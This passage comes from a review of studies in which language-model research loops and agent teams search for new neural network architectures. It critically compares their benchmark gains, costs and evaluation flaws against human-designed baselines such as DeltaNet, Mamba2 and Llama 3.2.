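The most relevant comparison tests a strong model, GPT-5, working on a language model. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed research ideas for nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, in batches of 80. One version of GPT-5 saw the results of earlier batches. The control kept the best of 80, 160 or 240 independent proposals. The two were about level after the first batch, when neither had seen any results, and the version that saw results was ahead after the second and third. This suggests that test results help a strong model find better ideas. But the comparison covers only three batches, and it tested research ideas in general, not specifically architectures.

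Iteration could matter more or less as models improve. A stronger model writes better first designs, which leaves less room for improvement, but it may also learn more from each result. *SPLICE* (2026) offers a little evidence from a different problem, the search for prompts that help a model answer hard science questions. Averaged over six models, the best iterative method scored 64.6% and the best of ten independent prompts scored 63.3%, a difference well within the noise. Iteration did best when the prompts were for frontier models, and no method consistently won for small ones. However, the same model proposed all the prompts, so the experiment did not test whether stronger models are better at using feedback.

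Small tasks may also hide differences between models. When Jeong and colleagues replaced Claude with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with public weights, the loop found slightly better seeds on Spherical and CIFARTile. Qwen did worse at the harder programming job of dividing the seed into slots. Some of the alternatives it wrote were defective, and its error on the Language task rose from 2.44% to 52.88% after the conventional search. If a small model can match a frontier model at designing image classifiers, these tasks are a poor guide to what the frontier model could do on a harder one.

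The scores are also a problem because three of the studies trained their networks for a single epoch, which rewards architectures that learn quickly at the start. Zoph and Le's 2016 network classified over 96% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after full training. The best networks in the feedback-memory and 22-cycle studies reached between 62% and 72% after one epoch, and neither group trained them fully.

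Most of the reported gains are also measured against the model's own first attempt, which can be very weak. Khalid and colleagues note that a simple network with three convolutional layers gets 35% to 45% under their one-epoch test, while their model's first designs averaged 28.1%. To improve on current language models, a new design has to beat a well-tuned transformer, and turning a bad image classifier into a decent one does not show that a loop can do that. Genesys and ASI-Arch are a closer test because they train language models. Genesys includes a comparison with direct prompting, and ASI-Arch includes one with an existing search program called OpenEvolve.

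## Genesys and ASI-Arch, two searches over a thousand designs each

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) presents Genesys, which can redesign any part of a language model's block. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ASI-Arch, which looks only for better forms of linear attention. Both systems produced many designs that train properly. Their best designs beat the best human ones in the same tests by small margins, 0.03 points of average benchmark score for Genesys and 0.63 for ASI-Arch.

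### One cycle of Genesys

Genesys keeps every design in a family tree that begins with five designed by humans: a GPT-style transformer and four with fixed-size memories (Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT). In each cycle, software picks a parent from the tree, usually one that scored well at several model sizes. The language models then change one part of that parent (75% of the time), combine parts of two parents (20%) or start from scratch (5%).

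The first model, the proposer, reads the parent design's code and test results along with a few relevant papers, then writes a research proposal. Cheng and colleagues compiled a library of 297 papers by hand, and the proposer can also search the web and academic databases. A second model reviews the proposal as a hostile referee would. It searches earlier proposals for near-copies and gives a rating, and only proposals rated 4 or higher go ahead.

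Three more models turn the proposal into code. Genesys treats a block as a tree of units. A transformer block, for example, splits into attention and a feed-forward layer, and each can split further. A planner picks the next unit, a coder writes it, and an observer rates the code and checks that it follows the proposal. The coder can leave a gap for a smaller unit and fill it in later. Once a unit passes, Genesys freezes it, so a later mistake ruins only the unit that contains it.

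Software also checks the code. It runs the network forwards and backwards, trains it for ten steps to see whether the loss falls, and rejects it if training takes more than five times as long as it does for a GPT. To check that the network doesn't use the tokens it has to predict, the software changes the later part of a text and confirms that the outputs for the earlier part stay the same.

Designs that pass go on to training, and fewer of them get a place at each larger size. The plan allowed for 1,000 designs at 14 million parameters, each trained on 0.7 billion tokens, but only five at 350 million, each trained on 50 billion. The fitness score of a block B is its average benchmark score:

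F(B) = (1/MK) Σᵢ Σⱼ Perf(B, Dᵢ, Sⱼ)

Dᵢ is one of M benchmarks (29 in Genesys), Sⱼ is one of K model sizes, and Perf is the block's score on that benchmark at that size. The score goes back into the tree, where it affects which designs become parents.

Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Its language models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of o1, all from 2024. The proposals and code cost an average of $28.63 per design, or about $33,000 in total, excluding training.

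### Writing the code unit by unit

Freezing finished units should reduce how much code a model has to write to get a working block. Suppose a block has N units and the model writes each one correctly with probability p. Writing the whole block at once takes 1/pᴺ attempts on average, while keeping each unit that passes takes N/p attempts at single units. With five units and a 50% success rate, that is 32 attempts at the whole block, or 10 attempts at single units, which is about as much code as two whole blocks. This assumes that the checks catch a faulty unit as soon as the model writes it.

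Cheng and colleagues tested this by having different versions of the system write code for the same 100 proposals. They report that the full system's rate of valid designs was about 86 percentage points higher than with direct prompting, in which a model writes the whole block in one go. This implies that direct prompting produced a valid design about 6% of the time.

| Version | Valid designs | Token cost, relative to direct prompting | Lines of code |
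|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 50 | 181 |
| Without unit-by-unit writing | 73% | 26 | 75 |
| Without automatic checks | 30% | 10 | 167 |
| Direct prompting | about 6% | 1 | 49 |

The automatic checks made the biggest difference. Without them, the share of valid designs fell by 62 percentage points, compared with 19 without unit-by-unit writing. So most of the gain came from returning error messages to the model, which any iterated prompting loop can do.

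The full system spent 50 times as much on each proposal as direct prompting and got about 15 times as many valid designs, so each valid design cost roughly three times as much. Repeated direct prompting would have been cheaper if the only goal was code that passes the checks.

That code would probably have been worse, since direct prompting often produced trivial networks, such as basic convolutional ones, but the experiment did not compare how well the designs trained. Cheng and colleagues argue that the number to maximize is QE/c, where Q is the chance that a valid design is an improvement, E is the chance that a design is valid, and c is the cost of an attempt. The experiment measured only E and c. Given those measurements, the full system has a higher QE/c only if its valid designs are at least three times as likely to be improvements, which is plausible but untested.

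The 6% figure also comes from 2024 models, which had to follow an unfamiliar code template. Current models would very likely do better.

### Whether Genesys's designs improved

Cheng and colleagues tracked the average fitness of a population of 50 designs as the search went on. It rose from about 58.5% to a peak of 63.3% over 1,000 designs. They also ran the first 300 designs with parts of the system removed. The gains below are relative to each version's starting fitness.

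| Version | Gain in average fitness after 300 designs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 4.1% |
| No access to papers | 3.4% |
| No test results | 2.2% |
| Only the five human designs as parents | 0.01% |

The last row comes closest to a run of independent requests, because every proposal starts from the same human designs. Its average did not change, as expected from independent requests. The version without test results picked its parents at random and still made about half the full gain, so some of the improvement came from building on earlier designs without knowing how they had scored. Many more of its designs also failed during training and testing (27%, compared with 9%).

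The trend is much weaker at the level of single designs. The correlation between a design's place in the sequence and its fitness was only 0.14. Among proposals that the reviewer passed, its ratings had almost no correlation with fitness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a rating below 3, and GPT-4o used only five different ratings. These results fit the earlier argument that reading a design reveals little about how it will train, at least to models of that generation.

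At the end, Cheng and colleagues trained the five best designs at 350 million parameters and compared them on nine benchmarks with five human designs (with RWKV7 in place of RWKV6). They report that the discovered designs won on six of the nine, where a win means that the best of the five discovered designs beat the best of the five human ones. Two equally good groups would split the benchmarks about evenly, so six out of nine is weak evidence.

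On average, though, the best discovered design, Geogate, barely beat the GPT, with 61.81% to 61.78%. The other four discovered designs scored between 59.05% and 60.61%, below the GPT, Mamba2 (61.45%) and RWKV7 (61.14%). At 125 million parameters, the top two were again almost level, with 58.39% for a Genesys design and 58.37% for Mamba2. Geogate is itself a transformer with a modified, gated form of attention. Genesys can produce designs about as good as well-known human ones, which is an achievement for models from 2024, but these results don't show that it found anything better.

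### One cycle of ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch has a narrower task. It starts from DeltaNet and searches for a better attention layer whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. Language models fill three roles, the Researcher, the Engineer and the Analyzer, which share a database of past experiments.

The Researcher receives the code of a high-scoring design, along with results and notes from related ones. It writes a complete new layer and a short explanation of the change. Under its instructions, it must not change the layer's inputs and outputs or let the network see future tokens, and it should make major changes instead of small tweaks.

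The Engineer trains a network of about 20 million parameters that uses the new layer on 1 billion tokens. If something goes wrong, the code goes back for revision. The system also stops runs that look faulty before they waste much computing time.

The Analyzer reads the design's training logs and scores, along with the results of its parent and siblings. These designs usually share most of their code, so a difference in score gives a hint about what a particular component does. The Analyzer then describes the design's main weakness, and software uses that description to search notes that another model extracted from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. The Researcher reads the matching notes before a later experiment.

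Xu and colleagues tried to keep the search from settling too early. For the first 200 experiments, new designs did not enter the pool of possible parents. After that, the software updated the pool only once every 50 results.

The fitness score has three equal parts:

F = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + J]

The first two are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark scores. Most linear-attention designs score within a few percent of each other, so σ is an S-shaped function that spreads out small differences and flattens large ones. J is a rating from another language model based on performance, complexity, efficiency and novelty, on a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet gets 10.

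The rating is the weakest part of the formula. A model's opinion makes up a third of the score, and in Genesys such opinions were almost unrelated to how well designs performed. A persuasive description might also raise the rating of a mediocre design. The effect is limited, though, because a design had to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks to pass the first filter.

The software discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network is seeing the tokens it has to predict. That assumption is almost always right, but the rule would also discard a true breakthrough of that size.

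### From 1,773 experiments to five finalists

The first stage covered 1,773 experiments and used about 10,000 GPU hours, or five to six per design. Of these designs, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. This is far higher than the illustrative 2% hit rate used earlier because most of the designs descended from earlier winners, the networks were tiny, and DeltaNet is a weaker baseline than its successor, Gated DeltaNet. The 76% is not the rate at which a single request would succeed.

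Xu and colleagues then removed designs that were too complex or had too many parameters, and retrained about 150 of the rest at 340 million parameters. (The original version of the paper gives about 400.) They call 105 of these state of the art. All 105 had a lower training loss than Gated DeltaNet and a higher average score on seven benchmarks, by 0.27 to 2.48 points. The term is generous, since the training runs were only 1 billion tokens long and the comparisons were within a single family of designs.

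The original version counted 106 designs. One of them, SpectralContextMixer, had a loss of 5.15 at the smallest size, much worse than DeltaNet's 4.57, though the results table listed the difference as an improvement. The revised list does not include SpectralContextMixer.

Finally, a larger test compared five designs with three human designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first on all 14 benchmarks, then on the eight that the search had used and on six new ones. The last column gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, where lower is better.

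| Model | All 14 | Eight used in search | Six new | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 17.00 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 16.66 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 52.01 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 51.79 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 16.65 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 51.61 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 16.05 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 51.48 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 16.18 |
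| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 51.11 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 16.26 |

The best design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Xu and colleagues describe FusionGatedFIRNet's gain as nearly three times Mamba2's. The ratio is correct, but it looks large mainly because Mamba2's gain was so small. FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over Mamba2 is 0.63 points. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons at this size.

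FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet was also much larger on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search (1.52 points) than on the six new ones (0.25 points).

AdaMultiPathGateNet scored lower than Mamba2 overall, entirely because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which it scored 56.27% against Mamba2's 60.52%. Gated DeltaNet did even worse on BoolQ (53.98%), which accounts for most of its gap to DeltaNet. If one benchmark can reorder the models like this, the exact ranking of the finalists is weak evidence of which is better.

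The perplexity results are clearer. All five discovered designs had lower perplexity than all three human ones, although HierGateNet beat Mamba2 by only 0.01. FusionGatedFIRNet's perplexity was 7% lower than DeltaNet's. The search had also used WikiText as a test, but a consistent drop in perplexity is harder to attribute to luck than a half-point gain in average accuracy.

### What FusionGatedFIRNet does

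A finite impulse response (FIR) filter outputs a weighted mix of the last few inputs. One path in this design uses FIR filters to mix each token with the tokens just before it. Another path is DeltaNet's memory matrix, which can hold information from much further back. For each token, the layer sets how much to take from each path.

A common way to decide is with a softmax, which makes the weights add up to one. With only two paths, that gives:

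output = w × local + (1 − w) × memory

More of one path then means less of the other. FusionGatedFIRNet gives each path its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other gate:

output = g₁ × local + g₂ × memory

Suppose the next word depends on both the grammar of the current phrase and a name from several pages ago. The softmax version could take half of each, while the gated version could take 90% of both, or 10% of both if neither is useful.

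The design also lets old contents of the memory fade. Attention layers run several copies of the same calculation in parallel, called heads, and each head here learns its own rate of fading. Gated DeltaNet has a similar factor, αₜ, but calculates it from the input at each token. Independent gates and short filters were also familiar parts, so only the combination is new. This is typical of the search, since most of the ideas in the 105 designs came from the paper notes or from earlier experiments, according to Xu and colleagues.

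The other finalists deal with the same routing problem. HierGateNet sets a minimum share for each path so that the network cannot switch one off entirely, and ContentSharpRouter learns how decisively to choose between the paths.

### Cost, other families and OpenEvolve

The discovered designs train more slowly than DeltaNet because their extra paths and gates take time to compute. They also use more memory. Both are serious drawbacks in a family of designs meant to save computation. The final comparison trained every model on the same amount of text, so the slower ones also got more computing time. With equal computing time, the 0.97-point lead would probably be smaller.

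The approach carries over to other kinds of linear attention. Xu and colleagues selected improved variants of three other designs and trained them at 340 million parameters. Mamba2's average score rose from 47.84% to 48.19% and HGRN2's from 47.67% to 47.81%. GLA, the weakest of the three, gained the most, from 45.55% to 47.60%. The gains for Mamba2 and HGRN2 are very small, and the HGRN2 variant did worse than the original on one of the two perplexity tests. This suggests that the loop is better at bringing a weak design up to the level of its rivals than at improving a strong one.

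Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that has a language model rewrite code and keeps the best versions. They found that 37.4% of ASI-Arch's designs were valid, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's. Depending on the software around the model, then, two research loops can differ more than fourfold in how much usable evidence they collect from the same number of attempts. Because both systems are loops, the comparison doesn't test whether a loop beats a single request.

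### Do discoveries grow with computing power?

Xu and colleagues plotted the number of state-of-the-art designs against computing time, and the points fall close to a straight line. The first version of their paper presented this as a scaling law for scientific discovery, in which doubling the computing time doubles the number of discoveries.

The graph shows the running total of designs that pass a fixed bar. About 6% of the 1,773 experiments led to one of these 105 designs. The total would rise in a straight line even if every experiment had the same 6% chance and nothing carried over from one to the next. If the search were getting better at finding good designs, the line would curve upwards.

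A user of the system would care more about the quality of the best design, which can grow far more slowly. If the designs were independent and their quality followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,773 would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 3,546 would be about 3.6. Doubling the search would double the number of designs past the bar but improve the best one only slightly.

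Two shorter runs with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 120 results each. Their highest fitness scores were 2.52 and 2.43 (before dividing by three), so the outcome does not depend on one lucky run. The runs also give some direct evidence about the pace of improvement, which came in a few jumps with long gaps between them. In the first run, the best score reached 2.35 within 20 results, stayed there until at least the hundredth, and then rose to 2.52. In a third run, where GPT-5.5 chose the papers for the library, the best score reached 2.55 by the 80th result and did not improve in the last 40.

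Much of the early attention went to the paper's presentation. It came out in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the Go program whose unexpected 37th move in a 2016 match became a symbol of machine creativity. The abstract also described the system as artificial superintelligence for AI research. Online critics objected to the tone and suspected that the best designs had scored well by chance. Others thought the engineering was useful but the stacks of gates and routers were nothing like Move 37. The October 2026 version has a plainer title, and its abstract no longer mentions superintelligence.

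### ASI-Evolve

In March 2026 an overlapping group published *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a more general version of the system. It uses the same kind of loop to design architectures, clean training data and write reinforcement-learning algorithms.

The results for language-model architectures in *ASI-Evolve* come from the same search as ASI-Arch's, with the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and table of five finalists, so they are not an independent replication. The ASI-Arch paper says the finalists trained on 15 billion tokens, while *ASI-Evolve* says 100 billion. Training on 15 billion tokens would be a short run for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a ranking after a short run may not hold with longer training.

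*ASI-Evolve* reports that 78% of the high-performing designs from the second half of the search built on designs from before round 900, so the later experiments mostly refined early finds. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system designs attention layers without writing the low-level GPU code that makes them fast. They cannot guarantee that its designs would run as quickly as the best human ones, even after full optimization.

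To find out which parts of the loop matter, the researchers switched to a problem that is quicker to test, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They ran each version of the loop three times. Without notes from the literature, the search started slowly but kept improving until it caught up. Without the Analyzer, it started well and then stalled for long periods, although some runs still reached a top score. This suggests that prior knowledge mostly saves time, while careful analysis of results keeps the search improving. Their relative importance could be different in architecture search, where tests are slow and noisy, because solutions to the circle problem can be scored quickly and exactly.

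The new architecture result is in drug discovery. Xu and colleagues tested more than 100 variants of DrugBAN, a 2022 network that predicts whether a drug molecule will bind to a protein. They measured AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a real drug-protein pair above a false one. The best variant raised AUROC from 94.15% to 96.06% on the data used in the search. AUROC also rose from 79.15% to 86.09% for drugs that were not in the training data, and from 82.26% to 85.82% for proteins that were not in it.

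The main change was to the attention between the drug and the protein. The new version rescales the attention weights until every part of the drug and the protein gets a balanced share, which stops the network from concentrating on a few features. This technique, Sinkhorn normalization, comes from the mathematics of optimal transport, and the search took it from the literature.

On unseen drugs and proteins, the new design's lead over DrugBAN is several times larger than FusionGatedFIRNet's 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet, although the measures are not directly comparable. One likely reason is that DrugBAN had more room for improvement than linear attention, which many researchers had already spent years refining. On BioSNAP, another collection of drug-protein pairs, the new design scored 89.68% and DrugBAN scored 89.43%, but another human design had already reached 93.39%.

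## Searches that use fewer experiments and more capable agents

Genesys and ASI-Arch each tested more than a thousand designs and gained very little over the best human ones. In 2026, two other groups used newer language models for different tasks. Meta's AIRA project had agents rearrange standard layers and, separately, write new attention mechanisms. In October, a group from UC Santa Barbara, Penn State and LinkedIn published a search in which 16 agents made a total of 80 attempts to improve a strong form of linear attention. Both groups found designs that beat human baselines. But a search without any language model had already achieved most of the gain that AIRA got from reordering a transformer's layers. Much of the apparent gain in the 80-attempt search came from a retrieval score that was not confirmed in a fuller test.

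### Composer, a search without a language model

*Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a conventional search built at Meta, provides a baseline on the same task for judging what agents add. It treats a language model as a list of layers, each either attention (A) or feed-forward (M). A transformer alternates the two (AMAMAM...). There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible sequences of 16 layers.

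Composer uses Bayesian optimization to choose which orders to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses that model to estimate how accurate the untested orders would be and how uncertain each estimate is, and then tests orders that look promising or informative. Each test trains a very small network on synthetic token-manipulation puzzles. Acun and colleagues also tried a scaled-down sample of web text, but the resulting design only slightly outperformed Llama 3.2, a transformer that Meta released in 2024.

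After the search, the software groups the best candidates and takes the most common layer type at each position, which reduces the effect of lucky results. It then enlarges the pattern by repeating it ("stacking") or by lengthening each run of identical layers ("stretching"). The 6-layer search ended with two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers. The 16-layer search ended with two attention layers, five feed-forward, two attention, three feed-forward, one attention and three feed-forward. Both patterns have about half as many attention layers as feed-forward layers.

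At 1 billion parameters, the stacked design averaged 60.83% on six benchmarks and the stretched one 60.76%, compared with 58.69% for Llama 3.2 trained on the same 37.5 billion tokens. The new designs also needed fewer computing resources to run because they have fewer attention layers. The Sandwich Transformer, a human design from 2020 that also reorders the layers, scored 59.88%, so earlier work had already achieved more than half of the benchmark gain over Llama 3.2.

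Acun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between designs' results at the small size and at 1 billion parameters. A correlation that high would strongly support searching with small models, but it comes from only five designs. One of the five had no attention layers and another had only attention layers, so even an imprecise test could rank those two near the bottom.

### What agents added to Composer

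AIRA-Compose gives a similar task to language-model agents. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 11 agents with a 24-hour limit. The agents tested orders of layers in networks with a few million parameters, and the researchers scaled up the best patterns to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 designs in two families. The AIRAformers are rearranged transformers, while the AIRAhybrids also contain Mamba layers, which, like linear attention, have a fixed-size memory.

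| Design at 1 billion parameters | How it was found | Layer types | Gain over Llama 3.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer, stacked | Bayesian optimization | Attention, feed-forward | 2.1 |
| AIRAformer-D | Agents | Attention, feed-forward | 2.4 |
| AIRAhybrid-D | Agents | Attention, feed-forward, Mamba | 3.8 |

With the same two layer types, the agents' best design gained only 0.3 points more than Composer's. The figures come from two papers, so the training runs could easily account for a difference this small. AIRAhybrid-D did clearly better, but people had made an additional layer type available for it.

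The agents may also have had much more compute for their search. According to *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the AIRA paper whose details may be unreliable, each agent ran ten times, and together they tried about 2,300 different orders. Ten 24-hour runs for each of 11 agents would be up to 110 days of agent time, whereas Composer's search took roughly three GPU-days. The podcast also describes AIRAformer-D as heavy on attention layers, which need a lot of computation. Part of its small lead over Composer's designs may therefore come from using more computation during training.

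Pepe and colleagues also measured how quickly each design improves as its training budget grows. By this measure, AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer. AIRAhybrid-C scaled 37% faster than Composer's best hybrid and 23% faster than Nemotron-2, Nvidia's mix of attention and Mamba layers. (*AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, an online summary of the project, specifies that this was a modified Nemotron-2.)

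A design can have lower loss than another at every tested size and still scale more slowly. If AIRAformer-C scales 1.54 times as fast as Llama 3.2 and 1.71 times as fast as Composer's best transformer, then Composer's best transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2. Yet Acun and colleagues found that Composer's designs consistently had lower loss than Llama 3.2 at the sizes they tested. The scaling rate is mainly a forecast of how larger models will perform, and here it is estimated from models of up to 3 billion parameters.

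### Agents that write attention mechanisms

Agents in AIRA-Compose can only reorder layers that already exist, which is a long way from inventing an architecture. AIRA-Design is closer to the usual meaning of the question, because it asked 20 agents to write the code of new attention mechanisms themselves. (It also asked them to improve a small training script, and one agent narrowly beat the published record.)

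Pepe and colleagues tested the mechanisms on Long Range Arena, a set of tasks that require a network to use information spread across a long input. The best agent-written designs did not beat specialized human designs, but they came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text. According to *An AI Agent Swapped In Focal Loss*, Pepe and colleagues regard the designs largely as recombinations of earlier work, including Performer, Longformer and Conformer.

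The podcast also describes a test in which eight language models each attempted six AIRA-Design tasks 20 times, without any chance to revise. None of the 960 attempts produced a valid submission. If this is accurate, the models needed the loop to produce any usable designs, and with it they produced competitive ones. But, like the low success rate of direct prompting in Genesys, the result mostly reflects how hard it is to write code that fits an unfamiliar test program.

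### Sixteen agents with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to get more from each experiment. All 16 agents were copies of GPT-6 Astra with the same tools, but each received a different profile of about 2,000 words describing the mathematics, insights and working habits of a field, such as Bayesian filtering, computer caches or data compression by streaming algorithms. The profiles were meant to keep the agents from all proposing the same familiar patterns. The cache profile, for example, covers how to decide what to keep in memory and when to discard it. Only one of the 16 profiles was written specifically about linear attention.

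The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a 2026 successor to Gated DeltaNet that uses separate gates for erasing old content and writing new content. The agents could change how the layer stores, updates and reads its memory, but not the depth or width of the network. A round had six steps:

1. The software selects an agent.
2. The agent reads its private notes and the team's shared results, then proposes a change. It has to give the equations, explain why the change should help, and state what result would count against it.
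3. A technical reviewer, also an agent, checks the mathematics and the computing cost. If the proposal passes, another reviewer compares it with published work and the team's earlier proposals. Neither reviewer can see who wrote it.
4. The first agent revises the proposal. If it can't answer the criticism without replacing the central idea, it withdraws.
5. Another agent writes the code. The software rejects any design that takes more than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2, then trains the rest from scratch and tests them.
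6. The first agent compares the result with its prediction, updates its private notes and shares lessons with the team.

A rejected proposal or failed implementation still used up a round. Of the 80 rounds, 63 ended with a trained and tested design.

The search ran only 63 tests, compared with ASI-Arch's 1,773, but it probably used several times as much training computation as all of ASI-Arch's first stage. Each network had about 150 million parameters and trained on up to about 15 billion tokens, so each test took roughly 100 times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's first tests. The extra computation made each result a better guide to how a design would perform at a useful size.

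### Choosing who proposes next

The software gave each design a single score, called its utility. It divided the design's improvements over GDN2 in language modeling, common-sense questions and retrieval each by a fixed scale, then averaged the three results, so GDN2 itself has a utility of 0. An agent earned a reward only if its design beat the best one known when the round began, and the reward was the difference in utility between the two.

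In the first 16 rounds, every agent had one turn. After that, the software chose the available agent with the highest score A:

Aᵢ = r̄ᵢ + 0.25 √(log N / Nᵢ)

Here r̄ᵢ is the average reward of agent i, Nᵢ is the number of rounds it has completed, and N is the team's total. All three give less weight to older rounds, and a round counts half as much once the team has completed 32 more. The first term favors agents that have recently improved on the best design, and the second favors those that have had few turns.

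Suppose the team's total is 20. One agent has a count of 3 and an average reward of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.25 × √(3.00/3), or 0.35. Another has a count of 1 and no rewards, so its score is 0.25 × √(3.00/1), or 0.43. The second agent goes next because its score is higher. This rule is a version of the upper confidence bound, a common way to divide a limited number of trials among options whose value is uncertain.

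### How Context-First DeltaNet works

The search's best design was Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN). Like other DeltaNets, it reads a predicted value from its memory matrix at each token and uses the error to correct the matrix.

CFDN adds a vector m to the matrix. What the layer reads from the matrix depends on the query, while the vector contributes the same amount to every query. In the equation of a straight line, y = a + bx, the vector corresponds to a and the matrix to b. The layer adds the two contributions together to predict the value, then uses the error to correct the vector before it corrects the matrix. Leaving out a rescaling factor, the steps are:

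error = value − (matrix prediction + cβm)

new m = m + c × error

remaining error = value − (matrix prediction + cβ × new m)

The layer then updates the matrix using only the remaining error. The number c is a learned weight for the vector, and β is the average of the gate that controls erasing.

Suppose every quantity is a single number, with c = 0.25 and β = 0.8. The actual value is 10, the matrix predicts 5, and the vector m is 5. The vector contributes 0.25 × 0.8 × 5 = 1, so the joint prediction is 6 and the error is 4. The vector then rises to 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6, which raises its contribution to 1.2 and leaves an error of 10 − 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 for the matrix. The matrix update raises the matrix's own prediction for the same key to 7.85, and the joint prediction becomes 9.05.

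In this example the vector removed only 5% of the error. With the limits Liu and colleagues set on c and the other parameters, it can remove at most about 16% in one step. At the start of training, it removes about 0.4% if β is 0.5. But the vector's contents do not fade with time, so small corrections can build up over a long text. The extra computation is negligible, and the layer can still process many tokens in parallel during training.

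### Results at 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters

Liu and colleagues gave every design the same amount of training computation, so designs that needed more computation per word were trained on less text. This is a fairer comparison than ASI-Arch's. In the table, "common sense" is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, "planted facts" is a test of whether the model can find a fact hidden in a long text, and "real documents" is the average score on six retrieval tests that the search never used.

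| Measure | GDN2, 150M | CFDN, 150M | GDN2, 1.3B | CFDN, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (billions) | 13.53 | 13.53 | 87.18 | 87.17 |
| WikiText perplexity | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common sense (%) | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Planted facts (%) | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |
| Real documents (%) | not tested | not tested | 32.52 | 33.41 |

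At 150 million parameters, CFDN was better at language modeling and retrieval but slightly worse on common sense. At 1.3 billion, it was better on every measure. The lower perplexity at both sizes is the most convincing part of the result, but that advantage was smaller at the larger size. It fell from 3.1% to 1.9% on WikiText and from 4.4% to 1.6% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

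CFDN's 1.9-point lead over GDN2 on common sense at 1.3 billion parameters overstates its advantage over human designs. GDN2 did unusually badly on BoolQ, the same yes-or-no benchmark that changed the ranking of ASI-Arch's finalists, and this accounts for 0.8 points of the lead. Two older designs also beat GDN2 on common sense. Kimi Delta Attention, the best human design, scored 53.90%, 0.6 points below CFDN. On real documents, Gated DeltaNet scored 33.17%, only 0.2 points below CFDN.

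At this size, CFDN won six of the 14 combinations of task and text length in the test of finding planted facts, lost six and tied two. Liu and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so nobody knows how much these scores would change if the same design were trained again.

### A retrieval score that did not hold up

During the search, CFDN's utility was 1.04. Roughly three quarters of that came from retrieval, according to a back-calculation from the published scores and utilities of the four designs. Retrieval accuracy appeared to jump from 28.91% to 50.00% during the search, but it rose only from 25.79% to 29.76% in the full evaluation of the same 150-million-parameter models.

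The search used an easier test to save time. The software gave the model the first token of the answer and checked whether it would predict each of the remaining tokens, given the correct ones before it. In the full evaluation, the model had to write the answer by itself. The difference was enormous on the simplest task with texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Simplest retrieval task, 4,000 tokens | GDN2 | CFDN |
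|---|---|---|
| Test used during the search | 25.00% | 98.44% |
| Full evaluation | 19.20% | 1.00% |

CFDN could nearly always continue the answer once it had seen the beginning, but it almost never produced the answer unaided. Most likely, it stored the answer in a form it could use only after seeing the beginning. The design is not broken, since CFDN improved on other retrieval tasks in the full evaluation and scored 99.60% on this task at 1.3 billion parameters. But the search chose it largely because of a score that exaggerated its ability. A loop that keeps the highest of 63 scores will tend to find designs that benefit from flaws in the test, even if none of the agents tries to exploit them.

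Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored designs only on language modeling. Its best design had a much lower LAMBADA perplexity than CFDN (46.40 versus 52.33), but it did worse on WikiText, common sense and the average for planted facts. They conclude that a search guided only by language modeling may miss other abilities, because an average over many tokens gives little weight to the few that determine whether an answer is right. That is a good reason to test retrieval directly, although the design from the language-modeling search scored 33.40% on the simplest retrieval task at 4,000 tokens in the full evaluation, compared with 1.00% for CFDN.

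### How a failed revision led to the final design

CFDN came from several proposals by four agents. First, the agent with the linear-attention profile added the vector, building on Parallax, another 2026 design. A different agent made the matrix read and write relative to a learned reference point. This shift changes the size of the keys, and an agent with expertise in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections to compensate.

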